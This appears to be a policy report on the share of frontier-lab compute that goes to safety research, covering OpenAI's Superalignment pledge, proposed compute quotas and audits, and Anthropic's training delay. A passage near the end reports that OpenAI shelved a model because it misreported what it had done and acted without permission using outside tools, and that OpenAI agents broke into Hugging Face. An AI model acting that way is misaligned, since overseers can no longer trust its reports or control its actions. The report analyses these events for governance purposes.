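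Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. The study concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

This is weak evidence about Anthropic, because the company publishes many of its safety results on a separate alignment website that the study did not cover. The fall could also mean that the people who build products such as Claude Code began publishing more, as the study acknowledges. The problem with DeepMind's index is that it includes a lot of work in science and other fields that has little to do with frontier language models.

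The method adds errors of its own. If ten titles each have a 40% chance of being about safety, about four probably are, but the method rounds each chance down to zero and counts none. OpenAI's posts average only six a year, so a single post changes a typical year's share by 17 percentage points. The study also gives a major paper the same weight as a minor update.

Counts of safety staff are no more precise. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that everyone working on AI safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which suggests a few hundred people. But job titles are a poor guide to what people do, since an engineer who builds training software may spend half the week on a safety project. The definition of safety is again a problem, because a company can count its security guards or leave out its content moderators.

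Independent safety ratings do not measure how much compute companies give to safety research. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies on their safety practices. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* calls the index a much better version of its own exercise. The index is broader, but a company could earn a good grade for careful testing and open reporting while giving safety research very little compute.

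Even accurate counts of papers, people and compute would give different figures for safety's share of research. Imagine a lab with 1,000 researchers and $2.5 billion of research compute, where the safety team has 150 people and uses $150 million of the compute. Safety then has 15% of the researchers but 6% of the compute. Counting papers would overstate its share of the research, because the safety team publishes most of what it learns while the other teams keep their best results secret.

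| Measure | Safety | Whole lab | Safety's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publications | 60 | 150 | 40% |
| Researchers | 150 | 1,000 | 15% |
| Pay and compute together | $300 million | $3,500 million | 9% |
| Compute | $150 million | $2,500 million | 6% |

All four shares are correct. The compute share is the lowest because each safety researcher uses $1 million of compute a year, compared with about $2.8 million for each of the others. The publication share mostly reflects what the lab is willing to publish. If the lab published the capability results it now keeps secret, safety's share of publications would fall sharply without any change in the safety team.

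Because this report is about compute spending, the most relevant measure of safety research is its share of compute. That share understates the attention safety gets if safety researchers need fewer chips than other researchers. But developers have made their most specific promises about compute, and their critics have made their most specific demands about it.

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, over the next four years. It set up a team for this called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

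Many people heard this as a fifth of OpenAI's compute. The words "to date" make it much less than that, because they fix the amount at the level of 2023 while the company keeps growing. Working back from Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, with compute quadrupling each year, OpenAI had about 109,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. Taking that as the compute "secured" by July, to allow for chips on order, gives these amounts:

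| End of | OpenAI's compute (H100-equivalents) | Amount pledged | Pledge as share of compute | 20% of that year's compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 109,000 | 22,000 | 20% | 22,000 |
| 2024 | 435,000 | 22,000 | 5% | 87,000 |
| 2025 | 1,740,000 | 22,000 | 1.3% | 348,000 |

At OpenAI's average cost in 2025, running 22,000 H100-equivalents for a year would have cost about $200 million, roughly 2% of the about $9 billion the company spent on research compute that year. So if OpenAI had done exactly what it promised and no other safety research, safety's share would have been well below Anthropic's 6%.

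The result depends on what "secured" meant. If OpenAI had already signed contracts for three times as much compute, the pledge would have been nearly 7% of its research compute in 2025. That share would still have fallen by about three quarters within a year if compute kept quadrupling.

The pledge's wording, "over four years", let OpenAI deliver the compute late, when it would have been a very small share of what the company had. The whole pledge comes to 87,000 H100-equivalents running for a year. If OpenAI's compute quadruples again in 2026, it will have about 7 million H100-equivalents by December and could do that much computing in less than five days.

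Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month, before any of this could be tested. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its work had become harder and harder. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people who knew the team, that it had never come close to receiving its 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

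Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and said the company was committed to doing it, but did not say how much compute the team had received. Leike was a departing critic, and outsiders can't question Fortune's sources, but OpenAI could have answered both by publishing the amount and does not appear to have done so.

Other teams at OpenAI may have used a good deal of compute on safety, both then and later. But the pledge was for a particular problem, and the team responsible for that problem says it ran short of compute in the first year. The promise was hardest to keep that year, because 22,000 chips were still a large part of what OpenAI had.

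A pledge of 20% of OpenAI's current compute, rather than of what it had secured as of July 2023, would have required 348,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, at a cost of about $3.2 billion a year. Safety researchers might not have known how to use that much. But outsiders could have tracked the pledge more easily, because they would not have needed to know the July 2023 figure.

### A third of research budgets

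Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and colleagues called in *Science* in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* lists their proposal alongside OpenAI's pledge as an early attempt to reserve resources for safety. The proposal is hard to compare with the pledge because a research budget includes pay as well as compute. "Ethical use" also covers work that Anthropic's 6% may leave out.

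Applied to compute alone, a third would mean a very large change for Anthropic. There are two ways to get from 6% to 33%:

- Anthropic could keep its research compute fixed and move chips between teams. Safety research would get about 5.6 times as much as before, and all other research would lose 29%.
- It could leave other research alone and buy more compute for safety. Safety would then need nearly eight times as much as before, or about $13 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, and total research compute would rise by 41%.

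The second way would not slow capability research, and would increase the company's total spending. A rule that specifies only a share allows either way.

How much a larger share would help is mostly guesswork. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* assumes that half of safety progress needs no dedicated compute, for example because a lab learns from watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of all compute. Starting from a share of 5%, this gives

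speed of safety progress = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety's share ÷ 5%)

Doubling the share to 10% would make safety progress 21% faster, and raising it to 25% would make progress 62% faster. Nobody has measured these returns, and the true ones could be much higher or lower.

The formula also assumes that progress depends on the share of compute, not the amount. If the amount matters, 22,000 chips do as much good in a company with 2 million chips as in one with 100,000. If the share matters, perhaps because larger models need larger safety experiments, a pledge of a fixed amount like OpenAI's loses most of its value within two years. The paper tries both versions but has no data to choose between them.

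### Minimum shares and how to check them

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests stricter limits. The American government could require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve outside users and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for everything else.

Anthropic's paying customers used at most 27% of its compute in the first half of 2026. If research took 70%, and 6% of that research was on safety, then capability research took about two thirds of all compute. Under this proposal, it would have to shrink by more than 90%. Lifland and colleagues offer the proposal's percentages as examples, and want the government to adjust them as it measures how capable the models have become.

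They also propose a rule that would spare auditors from deciding what counts as safety research. Auditors would instead check that the company published all the code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company could still use that compute to improve its models, but its rivals would get the improvements too. The rule depends on keeping the exceptions few. Some safety results, such as a new way to get dangerous instructions out of a model, are risky to publish, and a company could withhold capability work by claiming the same risk.

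A later version of the group's ideas limits capability research directly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the blog edition of the proposal quoted earlier, compare a company's allocation before and after such a limit:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Misuse filters | 4% | 11% |
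| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns add up to slightly less than 100% because the proposal separately lists a small amount of customer use that feeds back into training.

Non-capability research rises from 6% of research compute to 37%, which is more than the third that Bengio and colleagues asked for, but its compute rises less than threefold. Much of the change in share comes from cutting capability research, which alone would raise the share to 17%. A high safety share can therefore mean that a company does a lot of safety research or little research of any other kind.

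None of these limits would work if companies could report whatever they liked. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that regular, audited reports on compute use should come first, so that a company could prove to its rivals and the public how much compute goes to each purpose. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks. Each would describe perhaps 30 non-capability projects that auditors pick at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked.

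Even a sample of 30 projects would catch fairly crude cheating. If a tenth of the compute that a company labels as non-capability research really goes to improving its models, the chance that all 30 projects are genuine is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. It would be harder for the auditors to recognise a disguised project from its description.

Dean and Larsen think stronger checks could limit the error in these reports to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to cheat. That may be accurate enough to enforce a cap on capability research, which uses most of the compute. But if the error is a percentage of all compute, it would be too large to verify a safety share of 4%.

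The main agreement that American companies have made, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, sets no amount of compute for safety research, so a company can fully comply whether it gives safety 1% of its compute or 30%. Six AI and chip companies signed the accord on September 29, 2026. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, they promised to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, have internal teams make sure that the controls work, have independent auditors assess those controls, and have a committee of each company's board oversee the results. The accord does not specify whether any extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research.

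## Why safety research gets the share it does

Safety research can get a small share of compute for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The research may mostly benefit people who don't pay for it. Rivals may overtake a developer that moves chips from capability research to safety. Safety teams may lack people and ideas more than chips. Or developers may do a lot of safety work but count it as ordinary product development.

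| Possible cause | What should raise the share | What would count against this cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most of the benefit goes to others | Liability for harm, or a subsidy | Developers fund expensive safety work that brings them no gain |
| Rivals overtake anyone who diverts chips | A limit that binds every developer | A developer with a clear lead still gives safety little |
| Safety lacks people and ideas | More trained researchers, or AI that can do their work | Safety teams ask for chips and don't get them |
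| Developers count safety work as something else | A wider definition of safety | The share stays small under a wide definition |

### Benefits that go to other people

Suppose a disaster would cost the world $100 trillion and wipe out a developer worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation Anthropic sought. A safety project that cuts the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 billion to the world but only $1.4 billion to the developer's shareholders. Shareholders who cared only about money would fund the project if it cost $1 billion but not if it cost $5 billion.

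Liability can close this gap only for smaller harms. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that optimists about safe AI, including President Trump, point to the civil or criminal liability that companies face if their products are unsafe. But a court can't make a company pay more than it owns, and after a large enough disaster there may be no court left to hear the case.

If this is the main cause, developers should spend most readily on safety work that protects their own customers and property. The little evidence available fits that prediction. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute it covers, whereas safety research got about 6% of Anthropic's research compute. These figures come from different companies and measure different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

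On the other hand, a loss of human control over AI would also harm the developers' own executives and staff, who may care more about that harm than about the value of their shares. Developers also publish much of their safety research, so their rivals can use it. A company that wanted to keep every benefit for itself would publish less, although publishing also helps with recruitment and reputation.

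### What rivals could gain

Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over the next five years. Developers need to outpace competitors to profit from that spending. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that employees at these companies keep asking themselves "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" This suggests that many of them would accept a slower pace if the choice were theirs alone.

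How much a developer would lose by giving more chips to safety depends on how strongly its progress responds to compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If Anthropic doubled safety from 6% to 12% of its research compute, its other research would have 6.4% less compute and slow by 2.9%, so a year's progress would take about 11 extra days. If safety got a third of the research compute, the share Bengio and colleagues proposed for whole research budgets, a year's progress would take two extra months. The delays would instead be 25 days and five months if progress fell in direct proportion to compute, which could happen if nothing can replace large experiments.

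A lead in this industry lasts a few months, so a developer that lost two to five months a year could lose its position, but one that lost 11 to 25 days probably wouldn't. Rivalry is therefore a much better explanation for why no developer gives safety a third of its research compute than for why Anthropic's share was 6% instead of 12%.

Anthropic said its numbers would shift if developers coordinated, which somewhat supports the rivalry explanation. But it was referring to three sets of measurements at once, including how much research AI does and how well people oversee AI agents, and it didn't say that safety's share of compute would rise.

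Competition explains OpenAI's history less well. The company had the leading model, GPT-4, when it made its promise to the Superalignment team, and the team still ran short of compute. Five sources told Fortune (2024) that the shortage got worse after the November 2023 conflict between Altman and the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Sutskever, the team's co-leader, was on that board and had voted to fire Altman. The timing suggests that office politics also mattered, which a rule binding every developer would not change.

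### Whether safety researchers need more chips

Anthropic says that safety research needs less compute than training frontier models. If so, giving it a low share of compute could be right even for a developer that cares a great deal about safety.

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-documented case of safety researchers having ideas they could not test for lack of compute. One of Fortune's sources said that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". This evidence covers only one team in 2023 and 2024, and most of it comes from people who were unhappy with the company.

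Without more people, though, extra chips would speed up safety research only to a limited extent. If Greenblatt's formula also held for safety research, doubling a team's chips alone would speed it up by 37%, doubling its people alone by 46%, and doubling both by 100%. Nobody has measured the formula's exponents for safety research. If the exponent on compute were 0.2, doubling the chips alone would speed it up by only 15%.

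A shortage of safety researchers is also only a partial explanation, because developers decide how many to hire and train. It can explain why safety research uses few chips per dollar of budget, but not why the budget is small.

AI could make this shortage of researchers matter less by doing their work. IT之家 reported that by August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude models made the ratings behind these figures, so the figures deserve some caution. If a lack of people is the main limit on safety research, its share of compute should now be rising, because AI that does the research needs chips to run on. Anthropic's data cover only a single week, so they can't show whether the share is rising.

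Some forecasters expect most work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, once AI can do most of it. A developer that believed this might give safety little compute now and much more later. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, rejects the forecast's assumption that a lack of capable AI holds back alignment research. It argues that structural barriers would remain even with more intelligent systems. If that is right, a developer that waits for better AI may make little progress with the extra compute.

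### Safety work that also improves the product

Some safety work makes a model more useful, so a developer would pay for it anyway. Suppose two projects each cost $100 million and reduce danger equally, but one also makes the model follow instructions more faithfully and brings in $150 million of sales. The developer will probably fund that one as product development, and only the other, which brings in nothing, will need money from the safety budget. A narrow definition of safety therefore excludes the work developers have the most reason to fund, and safety's measured share will be small largely because of the definition.

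Where to draw the line between safety and capability research is partly a matter of convenience. Westover and Sheffield consider the boundary too fuzzy for any definition to identify exactly which work improves capabilities. They would consider counting even narrow safety research as capability work if their definition proved hard for auditors to apply. A company's official safety share could then fall to almost nothing even if its researchers kept doing the same work.

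Dean and Larsen propose that companies log the chip-hours of every workload, along with details such as the model and data it used. Auditors could then calculate safety's share under several definitions. If the share stayed at about 8% even under a broad definition, labelling could not be the main reason it is small.

Labelling can't explain what happened to the Superalignment team, because its purpose was plainly safety. The team was meant to work out how to control models more capable than people, and a developer can do a great deal of instruction training without studying that problem.

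### Who should give up the compute

If a regulator wanted more compute for safety, it would have to come from either customers or capability research. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares the two sources. It models one developer over the same period as Gan's model of competing labs, from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists, a period that lasts 18 months at full speed. The developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The danger of permanently losing human control over AI grows as models become more capable, and safety research builds knowledge that reduces it.

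Taking compute from customers doesn't delay any new model. The only cost is that customers get less service until the period ends.

Taking compute for safety research from capability research doesn't affect customers at first, but it slows progress. Each percentage point of compute moved delays the end of the period by about three days. Safety researchers get more time before each new level of capability, which reduces the danger. But people also live with each dangerous model for longer, and customers wait longer for better models.

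Customers may also be waiting for more compute. When the frontier is reached, capability research stops, which frees half of the developer's compute. If customers can use all of it, their share rises from 45% to 95%, so they lose a lot from any delay. If the freed chips suit training but not serving customers, the customers' share stays at 45% and they lose much less from delay.

Taking compute for safety from customers therefore sacrifices less than taking it from capability research if customers would receive more than about 63.5% once the frontier is reached. Below that share, taking it from capability research sacrifices less. The table compares taking one percentage point from each when safety already has 14.8% and customers have 35.2%.

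| Customers' share at the end | Services lost by cutting research instead | Danger removed by cutting research instead | Cheaper source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 6% less | 25% more | Capability research |
| 63.5% | 25% more | 25% more | Equal |
| 95% | 68% more | 25% more | Customers |

The model assumes that the value of customers' service grows with the square root of their compute, so four times the compute is worth twice as much. The gain from reaching the frontier is then

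gain = √(customers' share afterwards ÷ customers' share before) − 1

Customers had 35.2% of the compute before. They gain 64% if their share rises to 95%, and 13% if it rises to 45%. The two sources cost the same when the gain is 34%.

### From 75% to 58%, and then to 51%

In the paper's main case, customers can use all the compute that capability research frees, so they are the cheaper source. The regulator lets them lose 11.5% of the value of their service over the 18 months:

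1. Because value grows with the square root of compute, customers can give up about 22% of their compute for that loss. Their share falls from 45% to 35.2%.
2. The 9.8 percentage points go to safety, which rises from 5% to 14.8%.
3. Safety knowledge grows 36% faster. It now halves the danger of a model of given ability about every six months, instead of every eight.
4. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%.

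The 75% is an assumption in a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose compute limits appeared earlier. The benefit of safety research rests on another assumption, that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the 75% to 40%. The model shows what follows from these assumptions but provides no evidence for them.

Customers could lose the same amount of service and get more safety if most of the safety work came early:

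| Rule | Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% (assumed) |
| Constant increase | 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| One change | 25.8% for the first 30% of capability gains, then 5% | 52% |
| Gradual decline | Over a third at first, 5% from the halfway point | 51% |

What safety researchers learn early reduces all the danger that comes later. Using compute for safety research early also takes less away from customers, because the developer's total compute doubles every six months and its models keep improving. One percent of the compute in month 12 is four times as many chips as one percent in month 0, and those chips run better models.

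Front-loading safety compute conflicts with the idea of leaving most alignment work until AI can do it. In the model, moving safety compute later relative to customers' compute can make sense only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive over the 18 months, and even then it may not.

If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, the gradual decline leaves it at about 14%, and if it starts at 10%, the decline leaves it at about 5%. The 63.5% threshold is the same in both cases. Someone who thinks 75% is far too high can therefore still use the model to decide who should give up compute, though the case for anyone giving it up is weaker.

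### What reverses the answer

The choice between customers and capability research is much less secure. This table shows when one source is cheaper whether customers would end up with 45% of the compute, 95%, or anything in between:

| Assumption | Main case | Research always cheaper | Customers always cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability research's share of compute | 50% | Above 64% | Below 42% |
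| Exponent linking progress to compute | 0.5 | Below 0.31 | Above 0.85 |
| Exponent linking customers' value to compute | 0.5 | At 0.25 | At 0.75 |

A developer with a larger research share loses less time for each percentage point of that share it gives up. If Anthropic's research shares were the 62% and 73% given earlier for 2025 and early 2026, then within a year it went from a position where taking safety compute from customers would set the company back less to one where taking it from capability research would. The paper concludes that such a developer should now take extra safety compute from capability research. That is reasonable but not certain, because the true research share could be lower.

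The exponent on progress measures how much a cut in compute slows research. With an exponent of 0.5, a developer that halves its research compute slows to 71% of its previous pace, but with an exponent of 0.3 it slows only to 81%. Greenblatt's figure of 0.45 is close to the main case and doesn't reverse the answer.

The least certain assumption is how much customers value extra compute. A lower exponent means that customers need their first chips badly and care much less about later ones, so cutting what they already have does more harm than delaying a large increase. The short-run price elasticities mentioned earlier imply an exponent close to zero, in which case taking compute from capability research does far less harm than taking it from customers. Given more time, though, customers may find new uses for extra compute.

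The answer also depends on how much safety research needs chips. If nine tenths of safety progress came from people's work and needed no dedicated compute, extra chips would achieve little, while slowing capability research would give those people more time. It would then be better in every case to take chips from capability research than from elsewhere. If safety research mainly lacks people and ideas, that is a reason to slow capability research, although it is also the best excuse for giving safety a small share of compute.

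Larger sacrifices for safety also favor taking compute from capability research, because each further cut to customers' compute hurts them more than the last. Once customers have lost about 30% of the value of their service, taking any further safety compute from capability research sacrifices less value than taking it from customers, even if they could use all the compute that research frees.

### Safety research that speeds up capability

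The paper also models a regulator who must fix the shares before knowing which of 13 accounts of how safety research works is true. In the ten where safety work doesn't advance capability, the fixed shares come within 0.15 percentage points of the best choice tested, if customers lose 11.5% of their service. When safety work also advances capability, the fixed shares can fall short by 5.9 points.

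The shortfall arises because customers get better models sooner and lose less service, so the regulator could have required more safety work. Knowing in advance whether safety work advances capability would remove the shortfall, but it would not shrink if the only thing known were whether safety research is unproductive. Auditors therefore have reason to examine what safety projects do for capability, as well as how much compute they use.

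Faster progress leaves less time to build safety knowledge before dangerous models arrive, so a project that makes models both safer and more capable can do less good than its safety results suggest.

### Why the model can't explain the present share

The model has one developer and no profit motive. A regulator chooses the shares, and the developer follows them. The model represents rivals only by requiring that each level of capability arrive no more than 12 months late. It can show which allocation would be best for that regulator, but not why developers chose the present one. Its 5% for safety is an assumption informed by Anthropic's estimate.

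The regulator's limit on customers' losses determines the gap between 5% and 14.8%, so the gap doesn't measure how much developers underfund safety either. If the limit were 34.5% of the value of customers' service instead of 11.5%, and all the compute moved to safety came from customers, safety would get about 31%.

Gan's model of competing labs includes reasons for them to hurry, but it also assumes a 5% share for safety at the outset. To explain that share, a model would have to let developers choose it based on how much a disaster would harm them, how fast rivals could catch up, and how many good safety experiments their researchers have waiting.

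## Whether developers spend less when rivals or safety concerns give them reason to

If rivalry drives the spending, developers should hold back when their rivals do and find it very hard to hold back alone.

### What a good test would need

In an ideal test, an accident such as a fire would put half of Birch's chips out of use for a year and change nothing else. If Alder then signed fewer compute contracts than a similar lab that did not compete with Birch, the difference would be a fair measure of how much of Alder's spending depended on its rival. Even this test would be slightly imperfect, because some of Birch's customers would move to Alder and give it a reason to buy more.

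No event has yet cleanly tested whether developers spend less when rivals or safety concerns give them reason to. The few frontier developers all compete with one another, so no unaffected lab can serve as a comparison. The companies also choose when to slow down and what to announce about it. Their spending varies too much for small effects to show. In the contest model, a firm cuts its spending by only 9% when its sole rival halves its own, whereas Anthropic's compute expense grew by 13% in one quarter of 2026 and 76% in another.

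The real cases are still useful, because the three explanations predict different responses:

| Event | Research needs | Customers and investors | Rivalry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rival slows down | No change | Perhaps more spending, to serve the rival's customers | A small cut |
| Every rival slows down | No change | Little change while demand lasts | A large cut |
| The developer's own safety tests go badly | A pause until researchers understand the problem | A delay if the fault would drive customers away | The shortest delay possible |
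| A method becomes much cheaper | Less spending on a fixed goal | More spending if use grows faster than prices fall | No change if every rival can copy it |

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

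Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, which delayed some launches, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability researchers. It said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research.

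These steps probably affected how Anthropic used its compute much more than how much it bought. The company already owed its suppliers $70.7 billion for the 12 months from October. It also continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei said would "make up some (but far from all) of the delay" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

The delay could still have shifted a large amount of compute to other uses. By the earlier estimate, a 100-day run of 10²⁷ operations costs between $1.2 billion and $5.6 billion, so six weeks of it would cost between $0.5 billion and $2.4 billion. Anthropic was spending about $4.6 billion on all compute every six weeks. If its next model needs a run of that size, the delay freed between a tenth and a half of its compute for experiments, customers or safety work.

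Anthropic has not said what it did with the freed compute. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on the forum LessWrong wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have been doing post-training anyway. Another replied that somebody would expose a fake pause. Anthropic has given outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, which makes a completely fake pause less likely. Neither point rules out a pause that happened to suit the company's schedule.

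The fourth-quarter accounts may help show whether the delay left Anthropic with chips to spare. If it did, Anthropic should have let some of its expensive short-term contracts lapse. If Anthropic kept renting at a premium, it had other uses for the chips that it considered worth the price.

A chip shortage could have contributed to the delay, since serving customers took chips that were also needed for training. Politics is another possible reason, because a new Congress would arrive in January and Amodei was asking for legislation. No direct evidence supports either explanation.

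Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Many things can move a newly listed share in a day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors would punish any company that slowed down.

### Six weeks or three days

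Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though he thought his group's model slightly underestimated the effect.

The two figures can both be right, because research continues during the delay and the postponed run can use what it discovers. Suppose the new model would have made Anthropic's research 6% faster. Getting it 42 days late would then lose 6% of 42 days' progress, or about two and a half days. If the model would have made research 25% faster, the loss would be more than ten days. The progress lost to a delay in pretraining therefore depends on how much each new model helps to build the next one. This calculation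 is a simplification, not the AI Futures Project's own.

The evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, ABC News reported. At that pace, a year that included a six-week halt to all development would still have brought about 77% more progress than a full year at the old pace.

The 14-day wait is shorter than the six-week delay but could matter more, because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland projected that if Anthropic kept the wait throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three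 and a half to five months.

A developer racing its rivals would prefer short delays like these, which it can end at any time. But a developer that cared only about its competitive position would probably have neither delayed nor moved its senior capability researchers to other work. Anthropic seems to have given up some of its position for safety, though only a small amount compared with what its critics think the danger requires.

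The delay may also have cost less than usual because OpenAI had problems of its own that autumn.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but cancelled the release in late September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

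This decision was costly for a company competing hard for customers, and a simple race model would have predicted a release with a warning attached. Commercial interests explain the decision better. Businesses don't want an agent that misreports its work, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another incident could have cost OpenAI more than a month or so of sales. The company's safety staff may have won the argument on its merits, but its commercial interests favored the same decision.

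OpenAI could not recover the compute it had already spent on training the model by cancelling the release, so the model became an expensive experiment instead of a product. OpenAI said it would focus on making future models safer, and it expected them to be more capable. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for a new model. There is no sign that OpenAI cut the $50 billion it had planned to spend on compute in 2026.

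OpenAI's trouble is also close to a test of how its rivals respond. In the six weeks after the cancellation, Anthropic kept adding to its commitments, which rose from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion between November 2 and November 10 alone. This doesn't show that Anthropic ignores its rivals. OpenAI had cancelled one model without cutting its research, and a rival that expected a better model within weeks had little reason to spend less. Many of the contracts must also have been under negotiation for months.

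### Willing to slow down, but not alone

Anthropic had committed to pausing under certain conditions regardless of what its competitors did, but it dropped those commitments in February 2026. It has since argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society the wider deliberation it needs. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes this statement from a secondary source.

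Then, in July, more than 1,100 employees of several companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for the tools to slow development together. According to the letter, industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). People could sign it without agreeing that the time to slow down had come. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, as well as OpenAI's Jain.

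By September Amodei thought it was time to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, and that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. Goertzel (2026) recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Altman and Musk quickly supported him, Hassabis did so more cautiously, and the White House objected.

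Racing firms should want this combination of a joint slowdown and no solo pause. In the two-firm contest described earlier, each firm expects to make $475 billion if both cut back, $250 billion if neither does, and $133 billion if it alone cuts back. A firm with those prospects would sincerely support an agreement but refuse to cut back first. If research needs alone set the pace, a developer that thought slower was safer could slow down on its own.

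A developer that cared nothing for profit could reach the same position. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post imagined one that puts the chance of a good outcome at about 80% if it builds advanced AI quickly itself, and at 60% if somebody else does. By those estimates, stopping while others continued would make a good outcome less likely. The reasoning is valid, but every developer can believe it is more careful than the rest, and they can't all be right. If all five leading labs reason this way, concern for safety will lead all of them to keep building.

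In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe this last point, but Anthropic alone would judge when that condition had been met.

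Lifland disagrees with him about how long a slowdown has to last. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead. But if negotiations failed because China was determined to race, he would resume development, as slowly as he could without losing.

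### What critics make of it

The payoffs that make a joint slowdown attractive to a developer worried about safety would also attract a cartel. Each firm in the example gains $225 billion from cutting back together, even though the example includes no safety risk. Companies that agreed to spend less on research could keep the savings, release models less often and face less pressure to cut prices. A developer's request for such an agreement is therefore weak evidence of its motive.

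Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and points out that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. POP RDI; RET;'s *dario, please!* (2026), a pseudonymous blog post, goes further, saying the September essay aims for an antitrust waiver for the leading labs and regulation of open models, which compete with them. The post offers little evidence about motive, but it is right that restricting open models would help companies that sell closed ones.

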